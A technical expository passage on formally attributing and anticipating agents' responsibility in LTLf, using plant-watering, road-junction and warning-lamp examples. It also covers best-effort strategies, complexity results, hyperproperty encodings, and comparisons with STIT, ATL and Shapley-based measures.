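The choice of atoms also matters. Suppose a single atom, *watered*, is true for any half-day in which the plant gets water, whether from rain or from the agent. Watering in the evening after a dry morning then guarantees success, because it makes no difference if it also rains. "Wait and see" now strictly dominates "never water", so "never water" is no longer best-effort.

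Stronger environment specifications change the picture too. With separate atoms, the results are:

| Environment specification | Never water | Morning only | Wait and see | Timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can rain at any time | best-effort | best-effort | best-effort | not best-effort |
| It rains at least once | dominant | not best-effort | not best-effort | not best-effort |
| The evening stays dry | not best-effort | not best-effort | winning | not best-effort |

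In the second row, "never water" is dominant but not winning. The strategy fails if it rains twice, but every other strategy would also fail in that case.

### Responsibility when we know both strategies

The definitions for fixed plans also apply here, with an environment strategy τ in place of the others' plans. An agent that follows σ is actively responsible for ω if σ is winning for ω under E and ω was avoidable. It is passively responsible for ω against τ if ω occurs but another strategy σ′ would have avoided ω against τ. This passive responsibility is *inexcusable* if such a σ′ also dominates σ for the goal ¬ω under E.

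A robot that waters a plant in the morning is actively responsible for the plant getting water at least once, if it might not have rained. If it always rains at least once a day, the outcome is inevitable, so the robot isn't responsible for it.

*Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, the 2024 preprint of the same work, calls this kind of responsibility "inexcusable". The 2025 version calls it "strong" and calls ordinary passive responsibility "weak". Not knowing what the environment would do doesn't excuse the agent, because the alternative was at least as good in every case.

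The timer shows the difference when the outcome is ¬φ, that the plant does not get water exactly once, and the weather does not depend on the robot's actions. On Monday it rains in the morning and the evening is dry. The timer waters the plant a second time, which "wait and see" would have avoided. Since "wait and see" dominates the timer, the robot's responsibility is inexcusable.

On Tuesday the morning is dry and it rains in the evening, so the plant again gets water twice. The robot is passively responsible because "never water" would have succeeded. Although the robot was following the same poor strategy, it has an excuse on Tuesday, because "never water" doesn't dominate the timer, and "wait and see", which does dominate it, would also have failed.

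### Responsibility when we only have the trace

We rarely know the environment's strategy. The trace shows only how the environment responded to what the agent did, and many strategies could produce the same responses. The agent is responsible on an observed trace if it is responsible against at least one environment strategy that enforces E and is consistent with the trace. The definition still assumes that we know the agent's strategy, which is reasonable for a program that investigators can inspect.

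At the junction, vehicle 1 is passively responsible for vehicle 2 not getting across, because vehicle 2 may have been waiting for vehicle 1 to go first.

This rule makes it very easy to hold an agent responsible. Suppose it rains both times and the robot never waters. If the weather doesn't depend on the robot's actions, no strategy could have kept the total to one. But the trace is also consistent with weather that would have stayed dry all day if the robot had watered in the morning, so the robot is passively responsible.

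The opposite rule, requiring responsibility against every consistent strategy, would be too lenient. Suppose a robot never watered on a day without rain. The trace is consistent with a strategy in which it rains whenever the robot waters, so the robot would not be held responsible. A better rule would restrict how the environment could have responded to actions the agent didn't take, but an LTLf environment specification can't always express such a restriction.

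This problem affects inexcusable responsibility less. "Never water" is best-effort when it can rain at any time, so the robot can't be inexcusably responsible for following it on any trace.

### From responsibility to dominance

As with plans, an agent *anticipates* responsibility under a strategy if it could turn out to bear that responsibility, which here means against at least one environment strategy that enforces E. The main theorem of *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* has two parts:

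1. The agent anticipates passive responsibility for ω exactly when σ is not dominant for ¬ω.
2. The agent anticipates inexcusable passive responsibility for ω exactly when σ is not best-effort for ¬ω.

The proof follows mostly from the definitions. If σ is not dominant for ¬ω, there is a strategy σ′ that σ doesn't dominate. So for some τ that enforces E, σ′ avoids ω and σ does not, which is the definition of anticipating passive responsibility.

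For the second part, suppose the agent anticipates inexcusable responsibility. Then some σ′ dominates σ, and for some τ, σ′ avoids ω while σ does not. Hence σ does not dominate σ′, so σ′ strictly dominates σ and σ is not best-effort. Conversely, if σ is not best-effort, some σ′ strictly dominates it. This σ′ avoids ω against some τ for which σ does not, and against that τ the agent would be inexcusably responsible.

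Based on this theorem, the paper recommends a simple policy of always choosing a best-effort strategy for ¬ω. Dominant strategies rarely exist for LTLf goals, so an agent often can't avoid anticipating ordinary passive responsibility. But if a dominant strategy exists, all best-effort strategies are dominant, so an agent that follows the policy avoids both kinds.

### Whether a best-effort strategy always exists

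When the horizon is fixed, the earlier argument about regret-minimising strategies also applies here. Repeatedly replacing a strategy with one that strictly dominates it must eventually stop, and the last strategy reached is a best-effort one.

Without a fixed horizon, there are infinitely many strategies and the process might never end. *Best-Effort Synthesis* instead assigns a value to each situation the agent could be in:

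- *Winning*: the agent has a strategy that guarantees φ from here.
- *Pending*: the agent can't guarantee φ, but it can still succeed if the environment happens to cooperate.
- *Losing*: φ is no longer possible.

A strategy is best-effort exactly when, in every situation it can lead to, it guarantees success if the situation is winning and leaves success possible if the situation is pending. We can construct such a strategy by combining one that wins from all winning situations with one that can succeed with luck in pending ones. In losing situations, the agent can do anything.

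This construction allows the agent to run forever, although an endless run counts as a failure. The 2025 paper requires every agent strategy to stop eventually, and under that requirement a best-effort strategy doesn't always exist. Suppose a robot has the goal F parcel, and a courier may bring the parcel at any time or never. However long a strategy waits before giving up, one that waits a step longer strictly dominates it, because the parcel might come at that step. If the robot may run forever, "wait until the parcel arrives, then stop" is best-effort. If it must stop eventually, the formula needs a deadline, which X last provides in the plant example.

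### Checking a strategy

A program checks whether σ is dominant for φ by searching for two traces that together show it isn't. In the first, the agent follows σ and φ is false. In the second, the agent acts differently at some point and φ is true. A single environment strategy must be able to produce both traces, so the environment must respond identically until the agent's choices first differ, after which its responses may differ too.

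For "never water", one such pair is a day with no water at all and a rainless day when the robot waters in the morning. The program finds such pairs by combining automata for the formulas, the strategy and the matching condition, then searching for a path to an accepting state. The earlier test for fixed plans also ran two copies side by side, but it required the other agents to perform the same actions in both throughout.

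The program must also discard traces that satisfy E only because of what the agent happened to do. Suppose E requires that it rains in the morning or the robot waters in the evening. The environment controls the rain but not the robot, so it can guarantee E only by making it rain in the morning. A dry morning followed by evening watering satisfies E, but no environment strategy that guarantees E would produce that trace. The program therefore removes every state of E's automaton from which the environment can no longer guarantee E.

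Checking whether σ is best-effort requires solving a game to determine what the agent could still guarantee from each state. The program builds deterministic automata for φ and E, computes which states are winning and which are pending, and then examines every state that σ can lead to. Among these states, σ must succeed from each winning state however the environment responds, and from each pending state for at least one response; it is best-effort if and only if it meets both conditions.

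For the plant, three situations are possible after the morning, if it can rain at any time:

| Water so far | If the robot waters | If it doesn't | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | succeeds if the evening is dry | succeeds if it rains | pending |
| Once | fails | succeeds if the evening is dry | pending |
| Twice | fails | fails | losing |

The timer fails the test in the second row because success is still possible after a rainy morning, but the timer waters, which rules out success whatever the weather does. "Never water" passes in every row. With the single atom *watered*, the first row becomes winning, and "never water" fails there because it does not guarantee success.

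### What the checks cost

The table gives the worst-case complexity from the 2025 paper. Each column shows how the complexity grows with one part of the input while the other parts stay fixed. Problems in 2EXPTIME can be solved in at most doubly exponential time, roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ.

| Kind of responsibility | Outcome formula | Environment specification | Agent's strategy | Observed trace |
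|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | polynomial | – |
| Passive, anticipated | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | polynomial | – |
| Inexcusable, anticipated | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | polynomial | – |
| Passive, on a trace | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | polynomial | polynomial |
| Inexcusable, on a trace | 2EXPTIME-complete (doubtful) | 2EXPTIME-complete (doubtful) | polynomial | polynomial |

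Checking inexcusable responsibility has higher complexity in the size of the outcome formula because it requires solving a game on a deterministic automaton. To find a pair of traces, a program can use the smaller nondeterministic automaton and generate its states as it goes. Complexity in the size of the environment specification is high in every row, because deciding whether the environment can still guarantee E also requires solving a game.

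The results in the last row rest on a theorem that conflicts with the paper's own definition. For a trace h, the paper constructs a formula E_h that exactly the environment strategies consistent with h enforce. For a day with neither rain nor watering, the formula is

(¬water → ¬rain) ∧ ((¬water ∧ N¬water) → N¬rain)

By the theorem, the agent is inexcusably responsible on h exactly when its strategy is not best-effort for ¬ω under E ∧ E_h. But under E ∧ E_h, the agent's strategy always produces h, on which ω is true. The strategy never achieves ¬ω, so every other strategy dominates it. If any alternative might have worked, the agent therefore has no excuse, and inexcusable responsibility becomes the same as ordinary passive responsibility.

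The definition and the theorem conflict when the robot follows "never water" on a rainless day. The robot has an excuse under the definition, because "never water" is best-effort under E, but not under the theorem, because watering in the morning might have worked. The table also lists two equivalent problems as PSPACE-complete and 2EXPTIME-complete in the same input, which is impossible. It is better to keep the definition, which compares the strategies under E alone, and to treat the complexity of the last row as unsettled.

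*Best-Effort Synthesis* proves that finding a best-effort strategy is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same complexity as looking for a winning strategy, which may not exist. In planning domains, where the environment specification is a set of rules for how actions change the state, *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) reports only a small overhead over computing winning strategies.

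### How good an excuse is

In the results above, an excuse is judged against a single goal, so whether an agent has an excuse can depend on how the designer divides values into goals. If the only goal is G¬collision, never moving is a winning strategy, and a vehicle that moves too early and crashes is inexcusably responsible. If the value base also includes crossing, the same vehicle has an excuse, because moving might have got it across. Parker and colleagues therefore define an agent as *liable* for violating one value only if the alternative would have satisfied that value and was at least as good on the whole value base in every case.

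Combining both values in one formula, F crossed1 ∧ G¬collision, has a worse effect. If vehicle 1 waits for one step and then moves only if vehicle 2 is across, it now has no excuse for failing to cross, because moving at the second step regardless would succeed whenever this strategy does, and also when vehicle 2 never moves. The formula counts a crash and a missed crossing as the same failure, so avoiding a crash by not crossing doesn't count in the vehicle's favor.

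The other difficulty is that dominance ignores how likely each environment strategy is. The preprint justifies dominance by assuming that the agent knows nothing about the environment beyond E and that the environment need not be rational, so the agent can't dismiss any environment strategy as unlikely. But a gardening robot that could check the weather forecast would know more than E, and could treat some strategies as unlikely.

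Suppose there is a 90% chance of rain in the morning and a 10% chance in the evening, independently of each other and of the robot. "Wait and see" succeeds with probability 90%, "never water" with 82%, and "morning only" and the timer with 9% each. A robot that waters only in the morning ignores the forecast and is very likely to fail, but it always has an excuse, whereas the timer is equally likely to fail and on some days has no excuse. This difference comes entirely from weather that reacts to the robot, and a sensible forecast would assign no probability to such weather.

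Dominance still works as a minimum standard. A strategy that strictly dominates another succeeds against every environment strategy the other succeeds against, and at least one more. It is therefore more likely to succeed under any forecast that gives every environment strategy some chance, so the agent can't defend choosing the dominated strategy by disputing the forecast.

Replacing dominance with "choose the strategy most likely to succeed" would be too strict. If the morning was dry and the chance of evening rain is 49%, watering succeeds with probability 51% and not watering with 49%, but few people would call not watering inexcusable. A probabilistic standard therefore needs a margin, and someone has to choose it. The standard must also specify whose probabilities count, because a robot that never looked at the forecast could otherwise use its ignorance as an excuse. Parker and colleagues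 point to separate work on responsibility for risk, which usually includes explicit probabilities. Until such a standard is available, it seems best to use dominance only to reject excuses, because an excuse it doesn't reject may still be a poor one.

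## What a formula about one trace cannot say

An LTLf formula can express that vehicle 1 never crossed the junction, but not that vehicle 1 was responsible for this, because responsibility depends on what else could have happened and a trace records only what happened.

### Two identical traces

Suppose neither vehicle has crossed and both skip twice, so that G¬crossed1 is true. In one case the action theory is the usual one. In the other, vehicle 1 has a dead engine and cannot move. Parker and colleagues treat an unavailable action as one with no effects, so both of vehicle 1's effect conditions for Move become false. (We also have to delete do(1, Move) from vehicle 2's condition for crossing. Otherwise vehicle 1 could still block the junction by choosing Move with a dead engine.)

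The two traces are identical. Each has three empty states, and both vehicles perform Skip at times 0 and 1. With a working engine, vehicle 1 is passively responsible for not crossing, since it could have moved while vehicle 2 stayed put. With a broken engine, no joint plan gets vehicle 1 across, so neither vehicle is responsible.

Suppose some formula ρ were true of a trace exactly when vehicle 1 is passively responsible for G¬crossed1. The truth of an LTLf formula depends only on the states and actions in the trace, so ρ has the same truth value in both cases. But ρ would have to be true in one case and false in the other, so no such formula exists. The same two cases rule out a formula for active or contributive responsibility, because vehicle 1 bears both kinds when its engine works and neither when it doesn't.

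De Giacomo and Vardi note that LTLf can express that an action happens only when its precondition is true, but not that the action is possible whenever its precondition is true.

A designer could make the two traces differ by adding a proposition *canMove1* to the states. But in general, whether an agent could have prevented an outcome also depends on what the other agents did and what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The added proposition would have to record the answer, so someone would have to work it out first.

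If the action theory, starting state and horizon are all fixed, there are finitely many traces, and a long disjunction can list those on which the agent is responsible. Sometimes a short formula is enough. At the junction, F collision is true exactly when vehicle 1 is passively responsible for a collision. But if a fault made vehicle 1 roll forward whatever it chose, it could no longer prevent a crash with a moving vehicle 2, and F collision would be true even though vehicle 1 was not passively responsible for the crash.

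### Formulas that compare traces

Computer security has a similar problem. One run of a program doesn't show whether the program leaks a password. We have to compare runs with the same public input but different passwords, and see whether the public output differs. Properties of sets of traces are called *hyperproperties*.

*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduced HyperLTL to express hyperproperties. HyperLTL adds the quantifiers ∀π ("for every trace π") and ∃π ("for some trace π") to LTL and labels each atom with the trace it describes. In *HyperLDLf*, De Giacomo, Montali and colleagues define HyperLTLf, a version for finite traces, and use it to compare records of business processes.

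The definitions of responsibility for fixed plans can be written in this logic. The encoding below is worked out here. Let T be the set of traces that the action theory allows from the actual starting state, with one trace for each joint plan of the given length. Let π be the actual trace, and write ω_π for ω with every atom labelled π. For a group J, the formula

same_J(π, π′) = G ⋀ (do(j, a)_π ↔ do(j, a)_π′)

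with the conjunction over every agent j in J and every action a, means that the members of J act identically on both traces. Then agent i's responsibility for ω is:

- passive: ω_π ∧ ∃π′ (same_others(π, π′) ∧ ¬ω_π′), where "others" is everyone except i
- active: ∀π′ (same_{i}(π, π′) → ω_π′) ∧ ∃π″ ¬ω_π″
- contributive: for some group J that includes i, ∀π′ (same_J(π, π′) → ω_π′) ∧ ∃π″ (same_{J without i}(π, π″) ∧ ¬ω_π″)

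The two engine cases have the same π but different T. With a working engine, T includes a trace on which vehicle 1 moves and crosses while vehicle 2 skips. With a dead engine, crossed1 is false throughout every trace in T, so there is no suitable π′.

For anticipated passive responsibility, T has to include the traces from every starting state the agent considers possible, and π only supplies the agent's plan:

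∃π₁ ∃π₂ (same_{i}(π, π₁) ∧ start(π₁, π₂) ∧ same_others(π₁, π₂) ∧ ω_π₁ ∧ ¬ω_π₂)

Here start(π₁, π₂) means the two traces have the same initial state. The traces correspond to the two copies of the domain in the earlier planning test. If T contains traces of different lengths, we must also require equal lengths, which De Giacomo and colleagues write as G(last_π ↔ last_π′). Adding this to the definition of active responsibility closes the earlier sunrise loophole.

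De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the worst-case complexity of checking a formula rises by one exponential each time its quantifiers alternate between "for every" and "for some". The passive formulas have no alternation. The active and contributive ones combine separate questions, which a program can check one at a time. But the method needs an automaton for all of T, which can be exponentially larger than the action theory.

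The encoding doesn't carry over directly to inexcusable responsibility. HyperLTL's quantifiers range over single traces, while a strategy corresponds to a set of traces, one for each way the environment could respond.

*Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (Frenkel and Rutman Moshe, 2026) encodes a notion close to active responsibility in HyperLTL. A *sufficient reason* for an effect is a set of input events such that the effect occurs on every run that agrees with the actual run on those events. If we treat the agents' actions as inputs, an agent is actively responsible for ω if and only if its own actions are a sufficient reason for ω and the empty set is not. The second condition rules out inevitable outcomes, since the empty set is a sufficient reason exactly when every run has the effect.

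Analysing individual events instead of whole plans can change which agents appear to contribute to an outcome. Suppose a toy plays a tune if Adam presses it at step 1 and either he presses it again at step 2 or Beth presses it at step 1. All three presses happen. Adam's first press and Beth's press together form a minimal sufficient reason for the tune. But Beth is not contributively responsible for it, because Adam's whole plan guarantees the tune without her.

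### Every second step

LTLf also has limits unrelated to alternatives. De Giacomo and Vardi explain that it can express exactly the properties of finite traces that first-order logic can. First-order formulas here refer to individual time points and their order, as in "there is a time point x with a collision, and vehicle 1 moves at every earlier point". *Star-free* regular expressions, which build patterns from choice, sequence and complement without free use of repetition, also define exactly these properties.

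Suppose a warning lamp has to be on at times 0, 2, 4 and so on, and may be on or off in between. Strict alternation is easy to write:

lamp ∧ G(lamp → N¬lamp) ∧ G(¬lamp → N lamp)

But this wrongly forbids the lamp from being on at time 1. No LTLf formula expresses the original rule, and the earlier method of filling in a table from right to left shows why.

Consider a trace on which the lamp is on from time 0 to time n − 1 and off at time n, the last time point. It follows the rule exactly when n is odd. If we fill in the table for any formula, every row stops changing once we are far enough from the end:

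- The row for *lamp* is true everywhere before the last column.
- A row for "not" or "and" settles once the rows it depends on have settled.
- The row for Xφ copies the row for φ from one column to the right, so it settles one column further to the left.
- Once the rows for φ and ψ have settled, the row for φ U ψ is true if ψ is true and false if both are false. If only φ is true, each cell copies the cell to its right, so the row no longer changes.

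For large n, the formula therefore has the same truth value at time 0 on the traces for n and n + 1. But exactly one of those traces follows the rule, so the formula is wrong about one of them.

Linear dynamic logic, LDLf in its finite version, can express the rule. Its operators contain a regular expression ρ. The formula ⟨ρ⟩φ means that some stretch of the trace starting now matches ρ and ends at a time point where φ is true, and [ρ]φ means that every stretch matching ρ ends at such a point. *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2019) describes them as guarded versions of "eventually" and "always". The lamp rule is

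[(⊤ ; ⊤)*] lamp

which means that the lamp is on after every even number of steps. LDLf can express everything that finite automata can. Smith and Vardi (2021), in *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, warn that the satisfiability method for LDL doesn't work on some formulas. They propose a variant that uses automata in place of regular expressions, with the same expressive power as LDLf and satisfiability still in PSPACE.

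The same limit can affect responsibility even when the action theory is fixed. Suppose a guard robot has to check the left door and the right door in turn, starting with the left and finishing with the right. LTLf can express this value:

do(r, Left) ∧ G(do(r, Left) → X do(r, Right)) ∧ G(do(r, Right) → X(do(r, Left) ∨ last))

Only a plan with an even number of steps can satisfy it. If the robot checks the left door at every step, it is passively responsible for the violation exactly when the number of steps is even. By the same argument as for the lamp, no single LTLf formula can express this condition for every horizon.

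LDLf can express it for any fixed action theory, but not when the action theory can vary, because an LDLf formula still describes a single trace. *Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics* (2025) notes the same limitation for infinite-trace logics that can express all regular properties.

### Deadlines, chances, knowledge and motives

LTLf can express a short deadline by counting steps. For example, φ ∨ Xφ ∨ XXφ means that φ is true within two steps. For a deadline in minutes, the trace needs clock times, and signal temporal logic is a more natural choice.

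A claim such as "the chance of a collision is below one in a million" is about a probability distribution over traces. Comparing traces isn't enough to express it, since two domains can allow the same traces with different probabilities. Clarkson and colleagues leave probabilities to future work.

HyperLTL can express knowledge. An agent knows φ if φ is true on every trace that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one, and *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) describes properties of knowledge as a branch of hyperproperties. For agentive active responsibility, we can require ω to hold on every trace that contains the agent's plan and starts in a state the agent considers possible, but someone still has to specify those starting states.

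Intention is harder to identify from traces. A vehicle might skip to let someone else cross or because its software has briefly frozen, and both the actual trace and the set of possible traces can be the same in the two cases. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner infer an agent's intentions from its actions and its beliefs, which they represent as probabilities. Parker and colleagues list this among the possible extensions of their model.

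LTLf also doesn't measure how badly an agent violated a value, as in the example of the hospital robot's horn. Robust LTL, which Paulo Tabuada and Daniel Neider introduced in 2016, distinguishes five grades of "always φ": φ is true always, from some point on, infinitely often, at least once, or never. On finite traces the second and third grades coincide, since both require φ only at the last time point. The grades measure how persistently φ holds, so they don't help to distinguish a minor collision from a serious one.

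### Numerical reward

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical *reward*. The reward at each step usually depends only on the current state and action, so it can't depend on whether vehicle 1 gave way unless the state records who crossed first. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) uses LDLf formulas to specify rewards that depend on the history. Adding the state of the formula's automaton to the world state makes the reward depend only on the current state and action again.

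With a fixed horizon, any LTLf goal can be written as a final reward of 1 if the formula is true and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward is the probability of satisfying the goal. Rewards can also express that ten deliveries are better than nine, or that a long delay is worse than a short one, which a single true-or-false formula can't. But a violated formula identifies the requirement that failed, which a low total reward doesn't.

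Goals about endless behaviour are difficult to learn from samples. Cambridge Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin proved in 2021 that a learner can guarantee near-optimal behaviour after finitely many samples only if the goal formula can always be decided within a fixed number of steps. Suppose one road is safe and another has a one-in-a-billion chance of a collision on each trip. Driving forever satisfies G¬collision with probability 1 on the first road and violates it with probability 1 on the second, but no number of test trips fixed in advance can reliably tell such roads apart. Over 100 trips, the risks differ by only one in ten million, so choosing the wrong road hardly matters. Every LTLf goal with a fixed horizon is therefore learnable in this sense.

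Rewards based on the trace don't capture responsibility either, because the vehicle with a dead engine receives the same total as the vehicle that chose to wait. *Difference rewards*, introduced by David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, subtract from the group's total what the group would have received if one agent had taken a default action instead. This resembles passive responsibility, but with only one alternative. If the default is Skip, a vehicle that skips always gets a difference of zero, even if moving would have got it across.

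### Where other frameworks find the alternatives

STIT logic includes the alternatives in its models. Each choice an agent could make leaves some futures open and excludes others, and an agent sees to it that φ if φ is true in every future its choice leaves open. "Sees to it that" is an operator of the language, so formulas can nest it, for example to express that one agent saw to it that another could not prevent a crash. But STIT has no compact action theory from which to generate the choices and futures. Andreas Herzig and François Schwarzentruber also proved in 2008 that no algorithm can decide satisfiability for the group version with three or more agents.

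In alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), the formula ⟨⟨J⟩⟩φ means that group J has a strategy that guarantees φ. Vahid Yazdanpanah and colleagues (2019) base their account of responsibility on what agents can guarantee and what they know. This approach handles agents that react to events. If agents observe everything, checking ordinary ATL formulas takes polynomial time in the size of an explicit model, but checking becomes undecidable when agents have limited information and unlimited memory.

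Requiring a guaranteed alternative is also a demanding test of responsibility. At the junction, vehicle 1 can guarantee that there is no collision (⟨⟨1⟩⟩G¬collision is true) but not that it will cross (⟨⟨1⟩⟩F crossed1 is false). Under this test, as under Naumov and Tao's account of blame, vehicle 1 could therefore be responsible for a collision but never for failing to cross. An advantage of Naumov and Tao's logic is its proof system, which lets them derive general claims about blame from axioms.

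Christel Baier, Florian Funke and Rupak Majumdar use game trees in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021). These trees can include chance events, which the action theories of Parker and colleagues lack. In one definition, a group is responsible if it could have avoided the outcome while the others' strategies and the chance events stayed fixed. In another, the group must at some point have had a strategy that would have avoided the outcome in every case it considered possible. Parker and colleagues note that their action theories are exponentially more compact than such games.

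Baier and colleagues also divide responsibility numerically, using the *Shapley value* from economics. If the agents join a group one at a time in random order, an agent's share is the probability that the group first becomes responsible when that agent joins.

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern (2004) measure degree of responsibility differently, using *structural causal models*. These describe a situation with variables and equations, so changing one variable and recalculating the rest gives an alternative situation. An agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the agent's own action makes the difference. If a vote passes 11–0, five other votes have to change before any one voter is decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

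The table applies both measures to the men who push a car off a cliff, when it takes two of them to move it.

| Measure | All three push | Men 1 and 2 push, man 3 watches |
|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern's degree | 1/2 each | 1, 1 and 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 each | 1/2, 1/2 and 0 |

The Shapley value divides a fixed total, so each person's share falls as more people join in, whereas under Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility two people can both be fully responsible. Neither measure gives a percentage of guilt. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* warns against comparing its values between different plays or models, and *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains that such numbers may be meaningful only for ranking.

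Structural models can also handle cases where one cause pre-empts another. In a standard example, which Frenkel and Rutman Moshe discuss, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and Suzy's hits first. Either throw alone would be a sufficient reason for the bottle to break. If each throw was enough to guarantee this, both children are also actively responsible for it under the plan-based definitions, like the assassin who shot a man already dead from poison. Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of *actual causality* identifies only Suzy's throw as the cause. To get this result, the modeller has to include variables for the relevant details of the process, in this case whose rock hit the bottle. The definition is also difficult to get right, and Halpern and Pearl's original version has been revised twice.

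In *Responsibility and verification*, Mascle, Baier and colleagues (2021) measure how important each component of a system is for a temporal specification. They give an adversary control of one or more components, test whether the rest can still satisfy the specification, and compute Shapley values from the results. At the junction, either vehicle can prevent a collision by never moving, but an adversary that controls both can make them crash. By symmetry, each vehicle has an importance of 1/2 for G¬collision. These values could help a designer decide which components need the most protection, but they can't be used to assign responsibility for a particular crash, because they aren't computed from the actual trace.

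Coenen and colleagues introduced *temporal causality*, which starts with an actual trace and expresses both the cause and the effect as temporal properties. *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (2025) gives the example of a system that receives two requests and then fails forever, where the question is which request caused the failure. *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (2024) explains that a list of events is often not enough, because it does not show whether two events were each responsible alone or only together, or whether a repeated event mattered once or every time. A temporal formula can make these distinctions.

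To find the cause, a program also needs a rule for which alternative traces count as most similar to the actual one. The automaton it then constructs for the cause can be very large, and the cause may be impossible to express in LTL. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe observe the same limit for their temporal reasons. In one of their examples, the effect is that an output is always on, but its most general sufficient reason is that the input is on at every even time step, which LTL cannot express.

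In temporal causality, a cause is a property of a system's inputs, which may come from several agents. If the cause of a crash is that both vehicles moved at step 1, we still need a definition such as passive responsibility to decide whether each driver is responsible for it.
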